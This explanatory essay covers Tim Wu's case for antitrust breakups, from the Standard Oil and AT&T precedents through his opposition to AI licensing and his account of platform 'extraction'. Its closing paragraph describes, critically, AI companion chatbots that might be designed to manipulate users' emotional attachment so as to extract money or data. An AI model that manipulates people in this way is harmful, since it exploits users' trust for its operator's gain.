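# Tim Wu's antitrust case for structural remedies in AI

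## Standard Oil, AT&T and the breakup as a legal remedy, 1890–1984

Tim Wu is a professor at Columbia Law School who served as special assistant to President Biden for technology and competition policy from 2021 to 2023. He argues that concentrated private power endangers prosperity and democracy, and that governments should resume splitting up dominant firms or barring them from neighbouring industries, a practice they have mostly abandoned. In recent years he has extended this argument, which relies heavily on history, to artificial intelligence. In *'The Age of Extraction'*, a podcast on Wu's latest book, Turner Lee and Wu (2025) discussed how Silicon Valley came to resemble the centralised giants it once set out to fight, including AT&T and IBM, and Wu said that history "works in giant cycles".

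That history draws mainly on the dissolution of Standard Oil in 1911 and the restraint, then the breakup, of the telephone company AT&T. There are few other cases to choose from. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, count AT&T as the only monopolist the United States has broken up under its main anti-monopoly statute in the past hundred years.

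### What the law forbids and what a court can order

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 amid public anger at Standard Oil. Its first section forbids agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing among rivals. Its second forbids anyone to "monopolize" any part of interstate trade, which means getting or keeping a monopoly by improper means, not merely having one.

A court that finds a violation can order a structural remedy, which changes what the company owns through a breakup or the forced sale of a division. It can also order a conduct remedy, which leaves the company whole but forbids or requires certain behaviour, such as licensing its patents to rivals. Crandall (2004) notes in *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* that courts have ordered conduct remedies more often. On his reading of ten prominent cases, these remedies achieved nothing or probably made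 consumers worse off.

Structural separation, the tool Wu likes best, is a rule that keeps the owner of an essential network out of businesses that depend on it. A court can impose it by breaking up a company that already owns both, or the government can impose it earlier by barring the network owner from entering those businesses. A company that owns the only telephone line into a house and also sells telephones gains by refusing to connect other companies' telephones. Regulators can order it to connect them and then monitor it indefinitely, or they can remove its reason to refuse by keeping it out of the telephone-selling business.

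### Standard Oil

Standard Oil's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent during the 1870s. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, attributes this mainly to railroad rebates, following work by the economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein. Refiners and railroads had both repeatedly tried and failed to stop competing on price. The railroads of the oil region then devised a plan for a chosen group of refiners, the South Improvement Company, to divide the oil traffic among the railroads. In return, the refiners would get discounts on their own shipments and "drawbacks", payments on the oil their competitors shipped.

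Furious oil producers killed the scheme within months. While it lasted, any refiner outside it faced ruin, and John D. Rockefeller, Standard's president, bought out the other refiners in Cleveland at prices they thought too low. Standard was soon big enough to demand rebates on its own, and it used them to acquire most of the remaining independents. Some historians regard the rebates as fair payment for the savings that Standard's large shipments gave the railroads. That view has some merit, but it cannot explain the drawbacks, because no saving to the railroad justifies paying one refiner for another's freight.

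Critics of Standard Oil objected to its treatment of competitors and its political influence, not to high prices. The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to under 10 during the 1870s, and in real terms it stayed roughly flat into the next century. When Ohio's attorney general sued to dissolve the company, the Republican organiser Marcus Hanna wrote to warn him that such litigation was a "great mistake" for a man in line for promotion. The attorney general won in 1892. Standard dissolved its trust, in which shareholders of many companies had given their votes to a single board, and rebuilt the same monopoly as a New Jersey holding company.

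The federal government sued Standard in 1906, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1911. The Court held that such a large combination raised a presumption of intent to monopolise, but it did not hold that size was illegal. The government had to make the presumption conclusive by showing that the company had grown "with the purpose of excluding others from the trade", and it had ample evidence. The order split Standard into 34 companies. Watzinger and Schnitzer stress that none of them kept enough control over pipelines, or enough buying power over railroads, to shut others out.

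Lamoreaux counts Wu among the Neo-Brandeisians, a school named after Justice Louis Brandeis that wants antitrust law to limit concentrated private power as well as high prices. Its members believe the country has entered a second Gilded Age, and Wu put the phrase "New Gilded Age" in the subtitle of his 2018 book. They see Standard Oil as evidence of the law's original purpose. The history supports them on this point, since Lamoreaux finds no attempt in the 1911 opinion to measure harm to consumers. But she also reads the case as one about conduct, and thinks policy should return to policing conduct so that it does not punish firms that grew by innovating. Standard Oil is a precedent for breaking up a company that excluded its rivals, but a poor one for treating size itself as the offence.

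#### The quarrel over predatory pricing

For decades the best-known charge against Standard was predatory pricing, selling below cost in a town until the local competitor gave up, then raising the price again. The government alleged this in more than a hundred local markets. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, examined the trial record and reported finding no instance in which the tactic had driven out a rival. He thought it irrational. Standard had instead bought its competitors, at a time when merger law was weak.

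In 1986 the Supreme Court cited McGee's article, among other work, for the view that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful", and plaintiffs mostly lost such cases before trial from then on. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, argues that McGee overclaimed. To show that Standard never priced below cost, McGee would have had to compare its prices with its costs, and he did not. In one episode, from Paris, Illinois, a former Standard employee testified that a price war had forced a dealer out of business, and a current employee denied it. McGee covered the episode in two sentences, and Leslie says the current employee's denial proves only that the two witnesses disagreed.

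McGee still has defenders. Wright (2013), in *What Would Predatory Pricing Law be without John McGee?*, disputes that McGee's article distorted the law, though he sets aside the criticism of its method. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* sides with McGee and restates the economic objection that a predator must later recover its losses by raising prices without attracting new competitors.

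Leslie seems right about the method. But the dispute over below-cost pricing matters less to the breakup than its length suggests. The Court relied on a long list of practices, and Lamoreaux's account of Standard's rise hardly depends on below-cost pricing. Even in McGee's alternative account, Standard built a monopoly through acquisitions.

#### What the breakup did

Little evidence shows that dissolution helped consumers. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) examined nine cases and found little sign, outside AT&T, that structural relief had raised output, lowered prices or increased competition. Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, draws on Crandall's work to explain why the Standard Oil breakup disappointed. The successor companies operated in different regions and hardly competed, and they had owners in common, which the Federal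 Trade Commission later suggested that Congress forbid. Standard had also been losing market share before 1911, as drillers found oil it did not control and cars shifted demand towards gasoline. Output seems to have fallen after the dissolution, but so much else was changing that the fall is only weak evidence against the breakup.

Watzinger and Schnitzer report a more favourable result. They found that patenting in oil-related technologies rose 14.9 percent relative to neighbouring technologies after the breakup (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 24.6). The result is interesting but weak. Patent records from before 1910 are so poor that they had to define "oil-related" using patents from 1931 to 1940, which risks selecting the fields that had flourished in the meantime. The rise also begins in 1913, when the motor car was transforming the industry.

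### AT&T: keeping a monopolist in its lane

Wu's favourite precedent is AT&T, and the decades before its breakup interest him as much as the breakup itself. On Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Are Big Tech's Regulators 'Cowards'?* (2025), he described a pattern in which AT&T would enter an industry and the federal government would push it out. AT&T built the first important American broadcasting network, but antitrust authorities told it to leave the business. It tried to take over film, and the Federal Trade Commission stopped it. It went into computing and semiconductors, and the Justice Department forced it out of both. Wu summed up the government's attitude as "We're going to let this industry grow by itself."

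He told the broadcasting and film stories from memory, in a few sentences. The exclusion from computing and semiconductors is better documented, because it comes from a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as an order.

That decree came out of a suit the government filed in 1949. AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, ran most of the country's telephone service and bought their equipment from their own manufacturer, Western Electric. The government wanted Western Electric separated from AT&T and split in three. The Defense Department, which relied on the research subsidiary Bell Labs, lobbied hard against this, and the attorney general eventually asked Bell which concessions it could make "with no real injury". The decree of January 1956 left the company intact. It required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and barred it from any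 business other than telecommunications. A congressional subcommittee later called the result "devoid of merit".

#### What free patents did, and where

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the settlement's effect on follow-on invention by counting patent citations, since later inventors have to cite the patents they build on. The study matched 4,533 Bell patents granted before 1949 with some 70,000 patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Citations of the two groups followed similar trends until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, as the settlement approached and then took effect, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more than the comparison implied. Young and small firms and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase.

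Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telecommunications equipment, the industry the suit was about. This was because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones, even though anyone could now manufacture one under Bell's patents. In the version they published in 2020, they again found a lasting gain in innovation only outside telecommunications.

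This fits Wu's view that restraining AT&T let other industries grow. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 suit with helping the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started". But the decree both made Bell's patents free to license and banned Bell from entering other industries, and the study's result could reflect either. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licensing agreements with Bell, so the decree excluded them from the free patents. Their citations of Bell patents did not rise, although they gained as much as anyone from Bell's absence. This suggests that the 17 percent increase came mainly from the licensing, a conduct remedy, and that the ban played a secondary role: free patents helped where Bell was not also a competitor, and the ban kept it from becoming one.

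Wu's larger claim, in *Antitrust & Industrial Policy*, is that limiting AT&T's power to exclude did more to grow the online services and equipment industries in the 1970s than subsidies could have, since Congress would have needed implausible foresight to know what to subsidise. The point about foresight is good, but it does not show that these industries would have failed to grow with AT&T in them. Langlois (2024), in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, thinks such accounts credit enforcers for what competition achieved, and that antitrust scrutiny has often slowed innovation or pushed it in directions nobody intended.

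### The 1984 divestiture

Complaints about Bell continued, and in 1974 the Justice Department sued again. It alleged that Bell had refused to connect rival long-distance carriers to its local networks, refused to connect other makers' equipment, and steered its purchases to Western Electric. The trial began in 1981. William Baxter, who ran the case under President Reagan, resisted pressure to settle from the Defense Department and others in the administration, and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T gave in on January 8, 1982.

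The settlement separated the local telephone companies from AT&T and grouped them into seven regional firms, the "Baby Bells". AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The regional firms had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines, and they could not manufacture equipment. These changes took effect on January 1, 1984, and quickly reduced Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases, from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

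To measure the effect on invention, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared 232 technology groups in which Bell had been active before the suit with 6,144 related groups in which it had not. From 1982 to 1990, patenting by US inventors in Bell's fields rose 19 percent relative to the others (confidence interval: 7 to 31), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent relative to a composite of similar companies, but by the same method the number of its most-cited patents rose. The composite is a slightly awkward comparison because IBM makes up half of it, and the government dropped its suit against IBM on the day the AT&T settlement was announced.

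Research also spread over a wider range of approaches. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*, explain this change by arguing that a monopolist has reason to hold back inventions that could hurt its existing business. For example, Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but management kept it from the public for fear that people would make fewer calls.

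They did not find some of the effects they looked for. Average patent quality stayed the same, and the wording of new patents drifted away from that of earlier ones by too little to rule out chance. Patenting in Bell's fields also did not change between the filing of the suit in 1974 and the settlement. This last result fits poorly with another of Wu's arguments. In *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020), he argues that the suit against IBM, which ended without a breakup, helped new computing industries to grow because prosecution itself changes how a monopolist behaves. That may be true of IBM, but in AT&T's case the settlement had a considerable effect on patenting after seven years of litigation had no visible effect.

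#### Other explanations

Crandall accepts that the AT&T breakup brought more competition but calls it overkill, arguing that a simple regulatory rule would have achieved the same. Watzinger and Schnitzer answer that regulators had spent decades on such rules and that the breakup's gains came on top of whatever those rules had achieved. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because the settlement combined new ownership with an equal-access duty, and patent counts cannot be used to separate their effects.

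New technology is harder to rule out as an explanation. Microwave towers had already let a competitor, MCI, carry long-distance calls without laying cable across the country, and fibre optics, digital switching and mobile telephony were arriving around 1984. Patent law and the rules for data services changed at about the same time. Leaving out software and data patents lowers the estimate only to 16 percent, and telecommunications companies also increased their research spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales, so the result does not only reflect a greater tendency to patent. Still, a burst of discovery confined to telecommunications would look much the same in these data as the effect of a breakup.

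The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave the regional companies a way into long distance, and they spent the next decade merging. One of them, SBC, bought two others, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name, and then bought a third regional company. Two more became the core of Verizon. These mergers cannot explain patents filed by 1990, but they mean the structure the court created lasted only about twenty years. American manufacturers also did not collect all the gains while that structure lasted. In 1978 the United States exported $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment than it imported, but by 1988 it imported $2.6 billion more than it exported.

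### The natural break

Wu is cautious about applying the telephone example to other industries. When his host on the Chicago Booth podcast, the economist Luigi Zingales, proposed forcing today's platforms to connect with their competitors, Wu replied that in telephone networks "there was a natural break", and that a regulator needs to "cut at the joints". A long-distance call leaves the local network at an identifiable point and passes to another line, which a different company can own and charge for. Officials could therefore order Bell to connect every long-distance carrier and check whether it had. Where no such break exists, the government has to create one inside a working system whose owner understands it far better and has strong reasons to sabotage the work.

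Wu was discussing orders to interconnect, but the 1984 settlement divided ownership at the same point. Zingales, who had sat on the board of an Italian telephone company, thought dividing ownership was the sounder course because he had watched a network's owner hold back the competitors it was supposed to serve. Watzinger and Schnitzer add that other firms must be ready to take advantage of a breakup. Such firms existed in 1984, and those that already held patents produced 63 percent of the increase in invention, most of them in fields where Bell had been active.

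## The Curse of Bigness and the first statements on AI, 2018–2023

Wu made his general case for reviving breakups in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), a short book that takes its title from Louis Brandeis. He argues that very large firms endanger self-government, that Congress passed the antitrust laws partly for that reason, and that judges influenced by the legal scholar Robert Bork later stopped applying the laws with that danger in mind.

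### Brandeis and the politics of size

Brandeis formed his views as a Boston lawyer fighting the New Haven Railroad, which the banker J. P. Morgan was building into a transport monopoly by combining some 336 companies. Brandeis found signs that the railroad was lying to investors, bribing politicians and paying off journalists and professors. The railroad was also badly run. Cost-cutting led to wrecks and derailments that killed 24 people in 1911. By 1914 the company was broke and the Justice Department was threatening to sue.

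Brandeis concluded that a company can outgrow its most efficient size because the organisation becomes too hard to control. He also thought that even an efficient company might be "too large to be tolerated among the people who desire to be free". In his view, people whose livelihood depends on someone else's arbitrary will are not free, even if they can vote. He wanted an economy of many small firms, like that of Louisville in his childhood. Wu admires this vision, though he admits in a footnote that the small businesses Brandeis praised were often his clients.

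Wu explains how size turns into political power by borrowing from the social scientist Mancur Olson, who argued that small organised groups usually beat large disorganised ones. If a tax cut would save each of 100 million people $500 but take $50 million of lobbying to pass, no single taxpayer has a reason to pay for the lobbying. Six firms that expect to share the gains from a favourable law do have a reason, and a monopolist does not need to coordinate with anyone. Wu concludes that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it corrupts politics, though he concedes that this is a slight overstatement.

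The logic is plausible but the evidence is thin. Wu's main example is the drug industry, which spent $116 million in 2003 persuading Congress to stop Medicare, the public insurance programme, from negotiating drug prices. He puts the industry's gain at $90 billion a year. But the industry's many companies lobbied together without merging. Wu also cites political scientists who found in 2014 that American policy favours business, but that does not show that mergers increase that bias.

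### Monopoly and dictatorship

Germany had tolerated monopolies in key industries, and Wu says that in the 1930s firms such as Krupp in armaments and I.G. Farben in chemicals backed the Nazi regime when other groups would not. They then became part of its war effort. Thurman Arnold, who ran antitrust enforcement under Franklin Roosevelt, thought German industry had become so organised that a Führer was inevitable, whether Hitler or someone else. Senator Estes Kefauver used the same history to argue for the Anti-Merger Act of 1950, warning that economic concentration ends in either fascism or state socialism.

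Farben's record supports the easily believed claim that monopolists make useful allies for a dictator, but it is much harder to establish that monopoly brings dictators to power. Wu relies mostly on statements by American officials and politicians of the period, several of whom were arguing for stronger antitrust laws, and Germany's lost war and depression are other possible causes. The statements are better evidence of what Congress feared in 1950, which matters to Wu's legal argument whether or not the fear was justified.

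Wu also offers a modern version of this argument. He writes that concentration yields "gross inequality and material suffering, feeding an appetite for nationalistic and extremist leadership", a line quoted by a reviewer on Competition Policy International. This is a separate causal claim, about voters rather than industrialists, and it depends on how much monopoly contributes to today's inequality.

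### Bork's one question

In the 1950s Aaron Director, who taught at the University of Chicago's law school, began to attack antitrust law for protecting weak companies from competitors with lower prices. Bork, his student, turned this into a claim about the law's original meaning, arguing in a 1966 article that the Congress of 1890 had wanted courts to consider only consumer welfare. The Supreme Court took up his phrase in 1979, calling the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription".

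Wu thinks Bork was plainly wrong about the history, and he can quote Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading scholar of antitrust doctrine and a critic of the Neo-Brandeisians, who found nothing in the legislative record close to Bork's conclusion. Wu argues that Bork succeeded because he offered judges a single question in place of several competing values, and a respectable way to dispose of hard cases.

*Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement?* (Hovenkamp, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of "consumer" welfare. Bork included sellers' gains, so he would have called a practice that earned sellers $100 and cost buyers $60 an improvement. Hovenkamp defends a definition that counts only buyers, under which the same practice fails. Wu's complaint applies to both definitions. Under either one, someone has to show a loss of welfare, and courts drift towards price because it is the easiest part of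 welfare to measure. They have little to measure when a monopolist scares off an inventor and the invention is never made.

In 2012 Facebook paid about $1 billion for Instagram, a photo-sharing app with a tiny staff and no revenue, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let the deal through. Neither company charged its users, so the deal had no user price to raise. Instagram was not yet much of a rival, and blocking the deal would have meant predicting that it would become one. Wu argues that agencies dismiss such predictions as speculative, which allowed Facebook and Google to buy many of their most likely challengers. In an interview with Lee (2019), he said that many of Facebook's acquisitions had broken the law and that the company "should be dissolved".

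One weakness of the Instagram example, which Wu does not really address, is that nobody knows what Instagram would have become on its own. It grew enormously under Facebook, and Facebook can argue that its money and engineers were the reason.

### The programme

Wu ends the book with an agenda that begins with merger review. He would set a higher bar for deals worth more than $6 billion, and suggests a flat ban on mergers that leave an industry with fewer than four major firms. He would also open the agencies' secretive reviews to public comment. As an example of what has gone wrong, he cites AT&T's 2018 purchase of Time Warner, where the court fight narrowed to whether cable customers might pay an extra 45 cents a month.

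He also wants the government to resume suing long-standing monopolists and to treat breakups as a normal remedy. He calls breakups effectively "self-executing", whereas conduct remedies need more supervision than the agencies can provide. The AT&T breakup, his favourite precedent, was only partly self-executing, because the settlement also had to guarantee rival carriers equal access to local lines.

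Wu's most radical proposal is the market investigation, which he takes from Britain. In 2007 British authorities began to examine the common ownership of seven airports, including Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted, and they eventually made the owner sell some of them without having to prove that it had broken the law. Wu would give the FTC a similar power over industries where dominance has lasted at least ten years, has no convincing justification and seems unlikely to fade. This would require a new statute. Market investigations are the most straightforward route for someone who objects to entrenched size, because the Supreme Court dissolved Standard Oil for its conduct rather than its size.

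### Protecting competition

The last item on Wu's agenda is a new test for deciding cases, taken from a 1918 opinion in which Brandeis asked whether a practice promotes competition or may "suppress or even destroy" it. Wu explained the test more fully in "After Consumer Welfare, Now What?", an essay in Competition Policy International's *Hipster Antitrust* (2018). Facebook sponsored the collection, which took its title from critics' nickname for the movement.

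Wu compares judges to football referees. Referees can call fouls, but they could not do their job if the rules told them to maximise "fan welfare". He proposes that an enforcer ask five things:

- Who is complaining: a challenger with a better product, say, or an incumbent in decline?
- Who is the accused, and does it have enough market power to affect competition?
- Did it offer something better or cheaper, or did it use sabotage, exclusionary deals and the like?
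- Is there evidence that it distorted or suppressed competition?
- Does the case touch on political values, for instance by preserving an influential oligopoly?

The two standards could lead to different conclusions about Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Under the consumer welfare standard, the government has to show that the purchase left users or advertisers worse off, or probably would. Facebook can defend itself by showing that the app improved faster under its ownership. Under Wu's test, buying a challenger instead of competing with it counts heavily against a dominant company like Facebook, and Instagram's later growth matters much less.

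Suppose a large retailer undercuts small shops while still making a profit, so shoppers gain and the shops close. Wu's test should clear the retailer too, since offering a cheaper product is competition on the merits. The two tests differ mainly when a firm has visibly shut out a rival but the harm to consumers is hard to prove. In practice, Wu is proposing to change what the plaintiff must prove, more than to protect small business for its own sake.

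### What the critics say

Hovenkamp writes about "movement antitrust" in general, a campaign whose supporters variously want to reduce concentration, raise wages, spread wealth and protect small firms. He thinks these goals can't be measured and often conflict. The worst conflict is between protecting small firms and benefiting consumers. A company that cuts prices or improves its products nearly always hurts its smaller or older rivals, so protecting those rivals harms consumers. A standard that counts only consumers is more practical because judges don't have to trade one goal off against another.

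Hovenkamp also says that the movement's general effect is "invariably" higher prices, or less output or innovation. That is too strong, given the rise in invention after the AT&T breakup, and the retailer example suggests that Wu's test need not have this effect. But Wu also approvingly quotes a 1945 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, who believed that Congress wanted to preserve small producers "in spite of possible cost", so it is reasonable for Hovenkamp to ask who would bear that cost.

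Wright, Dorsey and colleagues (2019), in *Requiem for a Paradox*, worry more about discretion. They recall that before the consumer welfare standard, the government challenged a grocery merger that created a firm with a market share of eight percent. They expect a vaguer standard to help powerful companies, which would have more to lobby about and fewer fixed rules constraining them. They cite as a warning the Federal Communications Commission, which reviews mergers under a "public interest" standard. It allowed the only two satellite radio companies, Sirius and XM, to merge in return for a three-year freeze on the price of the basic package. A year later, the merged company raised its price by 28 percent for customers with multiple accounts.

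This story is weaker evidence against Wu than it first seems. A merger between the only two firms in a market easily fails a test about protecting competition, and the Justice Department also declined to challenge it under the consumer welfare standard. The worry about discretion has more force against Wu's fifth question. In the book, he says that economics should govern individual cases and that political concerns should shape only the broad direction of enforcement, but in the essay he includes political values in the checklist for an individual case. A president who disliked a company's politics could use that part of the checklist against it.

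Wright and colleagues also deny that the existing standard overlooks quality and innovation, noting that the FTC has challenged hospital mergers over the quality of care and drug mergers over products still in development. The agency also demanded a remedy when the ratings company Nielsen bought Arbitron, because both were developing services for a market that did not yet exist. If the FTC could apply the standard to that deal, it could have applied it to Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Yet the Nielsen case also helps Wu, because one of the standard's best-known defenders opposed bringing it even though the standard permits such cases in principle. Joshua Wright, the lead author, was an FTC commissioner at the time and dissented because he found the evidence about the future market too speculative.

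### Wu's replies

Wu answers the charge of vagueness by saying that consumer welfare was never precise, because "economics does not yield answers, but arguments". He adds that judges who pick one value to maximise are still choosing values, and that Congress did not pick this one. He answers the charge of protecting inefficient firms by saying that the inefficient firm is often the incumbent, shielded by barriers that a court should remove. In any case, he says, Congress is free to protect small firms.

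According to a summary from ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Wu's "The Consumer Welfare Standard Is Too Tainted" argues that the law already seems to be returning to "protecting competition". It defends this trend as better for the rule of law and more realistic about what courts can do.

Melamed and Petit (2018), in *Before "After Consumer Welfare"*, reply that Wu misunderstands how antitrust law works under the consumer welfare standard. Wu does create a difficulty for himself by citing Judge Richard Posner in support of protecting the competitive process, because Posner wrote that the law protects it "as a means of promoting economic efficiency". If so, a judge who cannot tell whether conduct was improper will look at its effect on efficiency, which is the kind of question Wu's test was meant to replace. Wu admits that his test needs much more work. As it stands, it looks more useful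 against crude exclusion than in close cases, where judges most want help.

### In the White House

Wu helped develop the executive order on competition that President Biden signed in July 2021, which contained 72 initiatives across more than a dozen agencies. In it, Biden urged the antitrust agencies to enforce the law vigorously and reconsider their merger guidelines. He also affirmed that they could challenge completed mergers, as Wu had wanted them to do with Facebook's acquisition of Instagram. But an executive order cannot change a statute or bind judges, so market investigations and a tougher merger law remained proposals.

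Wu said on *The Problem with the "Big" in Big Tech*, a podcast by Hendrix and Rand (2023), that the administration had done well on antitrust but failed on privacy. He blamed turf battles among Democrats for the defeat of a strong federal privacy bill that Apple, the Chamber of Commerce and many Republicans had supported.

### Against licences for AI

Wu left the White House in January 2023, as ChatGPT was setting off a rush of investment and proposals for regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforce safety standards. Microsoft's president soon made a similar proposal.

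Wu opposed licensing AI in a Washington Post interview republished by Data Center Knowledge. "Licensing regimes are the death of competition in most places they operate," he said. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on a small company than on Microsoft, and a licensing system can determine who may enter the market. He also feared that a dedicated AI agency could favour existing companies and "freeze the industry even before it gets started". On the podcast with Hendrix that September, he granted that the big companies had some legitimate concerns, but asked whether the rules they were shaping would leave the market to three players.

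*The Curse of Bigness* helps explain Wu's alarm. In the 1912 election, Theodore Roosevelt proposed keeping the great trusts under federal supervision. Wu thinks the country was lucky that Roosevelt lost, because the plan would have fused economic and political power. Three licensed AI companies under one regulator would look rather similar to what Roosevelt proposed.

Altman's threshold weakens Wu's objection a little, since a start-up with a modest model would not need a licence. But the start-up would need one once its model became capable enough to threaten OpenAI. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, supports Wu in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). Wheeler had overseen more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and he saw a system meant to serve the public come to protect licence holders.

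Wu supported some regulation of AI. He wanted enforcers to use and strengthen the laws against fraud and deception, and he wanted AI systems to identify themselves without being asked. He also wanted Congress to fix laws that depend on a human state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, because they are poorly suited to machines. He wanted creators to receive a share of the proceeds when companies trained models on their work, much as composers do when radio stations play their songs. The title of his November 2023 New York Times essay sums up this position: "In Regulating A.I., We May Be Doing Too Much. And Too Little."

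To counter concentration, he proposed support for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and a publicly funded "public option". He based the public option on ARPANET, the government-funded network that led to the internet. The comparison is somewhat generous, because ARPANET did not have to keep up with some of the richest companies in the world. He also opposed subsidies for tech giants that were already profitable.

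Wu's dislike of a new agency is hard to reconcile with his other aims. On a podcast by the digital rights group EFF, he said that he had mixed feelings about a central internet regulator but that platforms needed "some kind of structural separation rules". He admitted that it was harder to say who would administer them.

### Dangers that competition does not address

The best argument for licences, which has little to do with monopoly, is that competition gives companies a reason to please their customers but much less reason to protect everyone else. A customer who uses a model to help build a weapon may be satisfied with it. Ten competing companies might also spend less time on safety tests than three would. Fraud laws mostly apply after the harm is done, which is tolerable for a scam but not for a catastrophe, and a licence lets the government intervene beforehand. Wu thought the debate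 focused too much on abstract risks and too little on harms already under way. That may have been a sensible view of priorities in 2023, but it does not show that the risks were small.

Wheeler takes a position between Wu's and Altman's. He describes fears that people will lose control of AI systems and that society will lose control of the people who use them. He rejects licences but wants enforceable standards for all AI and a dedicated agency to oversee them, which Wu resisted. He also doubts that licences could contain misuse, because capable open-source models are free to download. He compares their users to pirate broadcasters, including one whose laptop and off-the-shelf transmitter the FCC traced to a Brooklyn attic.

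The comparison counts against licensing, but it also raises a problem for Wu. Open-source models weaken the biggest companies' hold because anyone can copy and alter them, which also means nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

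## The Age of Extraction and its remedies for AI, 2025–2026

In *The Age of Extraction* (2025), Wu narrows his argument from big companies in general to platforms, businesses that host dealings between others. Amazon's marketplace, for example, brings together buyers and sellers. Every society has needed such places, and for most of history governments provided them, as Greek cities provided the agora. Wu objects that a few private companies now own the most important ones and use them for "extraction", by which he means taking far more value from users and sellers than they provide in return.

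In an interview, Columbia Magazine's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, Wu proposes measuring extraction by comparing what a company takes with what people would pay in a competitive market. A seller who stays on Amazon must get something out of it, but the relevant measure is how much less Amazon could charge if that seller had somewhere else to go.

### How a platform raises its take

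Wu's simplest example, from the Chicago Booth Review podcast, is the Tokyo fish market. Once most sellers go to one place, buyers go there too, which gives the remaining sellers a reason to follow. The market's owner benefits from keeping charges low while the market is growing. In Columbia News' *Can Economic Growth and Egalitarianism Become Balanced?* (2026), Wu recalls that small sellers made good money on Amazon during this stage and that Google carried almost no advertising.

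Leaving then becomes hard, because a seller who leaves alone loses nearly all the buyers, and a buyer loses most of the sellers. They might all be better off moving to a cheaper marketplace together, but nobody can organise the move. Small annoyances, such as opening a new account and typing in a card number, also keep people in place. The owner can also buy potential competitors. Wu dates the turning point to 2013, when Google bought Waze, a navigation app that relied on traffic reports from its own drivers.

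At that point the owner can take more from users, because few will leave over it. Feng (2025), reviewing the book in The American Prospect, cites Wu's example of the Charles River Bridge, a private toll bridge that opened in Boston in 1786. It had paid for itself by the 1820s, but its owners kept charging everyone who crossed.

#### Amazon in numbers

Amazon took about 19 percent of a seller's revenue in 2014 and more than 50 percent on average by 2023, according to Kainoa Lowman's review of The Age of Extraction in the Washington Monthly. A seller who made a kettle for $40 and sold it for $100 would have earned $41 in 2014, after Amazon took $19. At 50 percent, Amazon takes $50 and the seller earns $10. The seller would have to charge $162 to earn $41 again, which few buyers would pay.

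Part of the increase comes from sponsored results, which appear at the top of a search because sellers paid for the position. By 2024, sellers were paying more than $56 billion a year to make their products visible. If one of ten kettle sellers buys the top position, that seller takes sales from the other nine. If all ten bid, they sell few extra kettles in total, and Amazon keeps the money. Buyers see the highest bidder's kettle first, even if another is better. Wu told the Booth podcast that this is what "pure, valueless extraction looks like".

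"Valueless" is too strong, since an advertisement can help a newcomer with no customer reviews. The $56 billion is also roughly what Amazon reported for all its advertising in 2024, including video and display, so sponsored results must have brought in less. A bigger problem is that sellers' fees include storage and delivery for those who buy these services from Amazon. If a seller used to pay a warehouse and a courier and now pays Amazon instead, Amazon's percentage goes up but the seller is no worse off. The rise from 19 to 50 percent therefore overstates the increase in extraction, though extraction probably still increased.

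Lowman mainly criticizes Wu for hardly looking beyond Amazon. He lists other cases Wu could have used, including Google's 30 percent fee on publishers' advertising revenue and Uber's 40 to 70 percent cut of fares. He is also unconvinced by the book's political argument, in which monopoly leads to extraction, then to mass resentment, the failure of democracy and the rise of a strongman. Wu presents this sequence almost as a natural law and, as in *The Curse of Bigness*, offers little evidence that monopoly is a major cause of inequality.

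### Two futures for AI

Wu thinks AI could end the power of today's platforms or make it permanent. The hopeful case rests on precedents such as the telephone replacing the telegraph and the car replacing the horse. In Boardroom's *Tim Wu on 'The Age of Extraction'*, he points out that people can now get information from ChatGPT without seeing many advertisements, and asks what use Google would be if that became the default. A new company would then have displaced Google, after decades of complaints had failed to do so.

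In the other future, the platforms take control of AI first. On the Booth podcast, Wu compared Google to Kronos, the Greek god who swallowed his children so that none could overthrow him. Google saw at least ten years ago that AI threatened its search business, so it bought the British lab DeepMind and hired as many of the leading scientists as it could. Wu thinks that without antitrust scrutiny someone would have tried to buy OpenAI, and that Microsoft came close. In the book, he writes that the AI market appears "headed in the direction of reinforcing" the platforms' advantage. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic.

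Emotional attachment could make such a monopoly last. Wu argues that a company whose business depends on people not leaving will sooner or later try to make them fond of its chatbot. He calls it manipulative to design an AI friend or lover to extract money or data, and says the law may eventually have to forbid it. This attachment would be harder for a competitor to overcome than older kinds of lock-in, because a competitor can import someone's address book or match a price but cannot easily replace a companion that person has confided in for two years.

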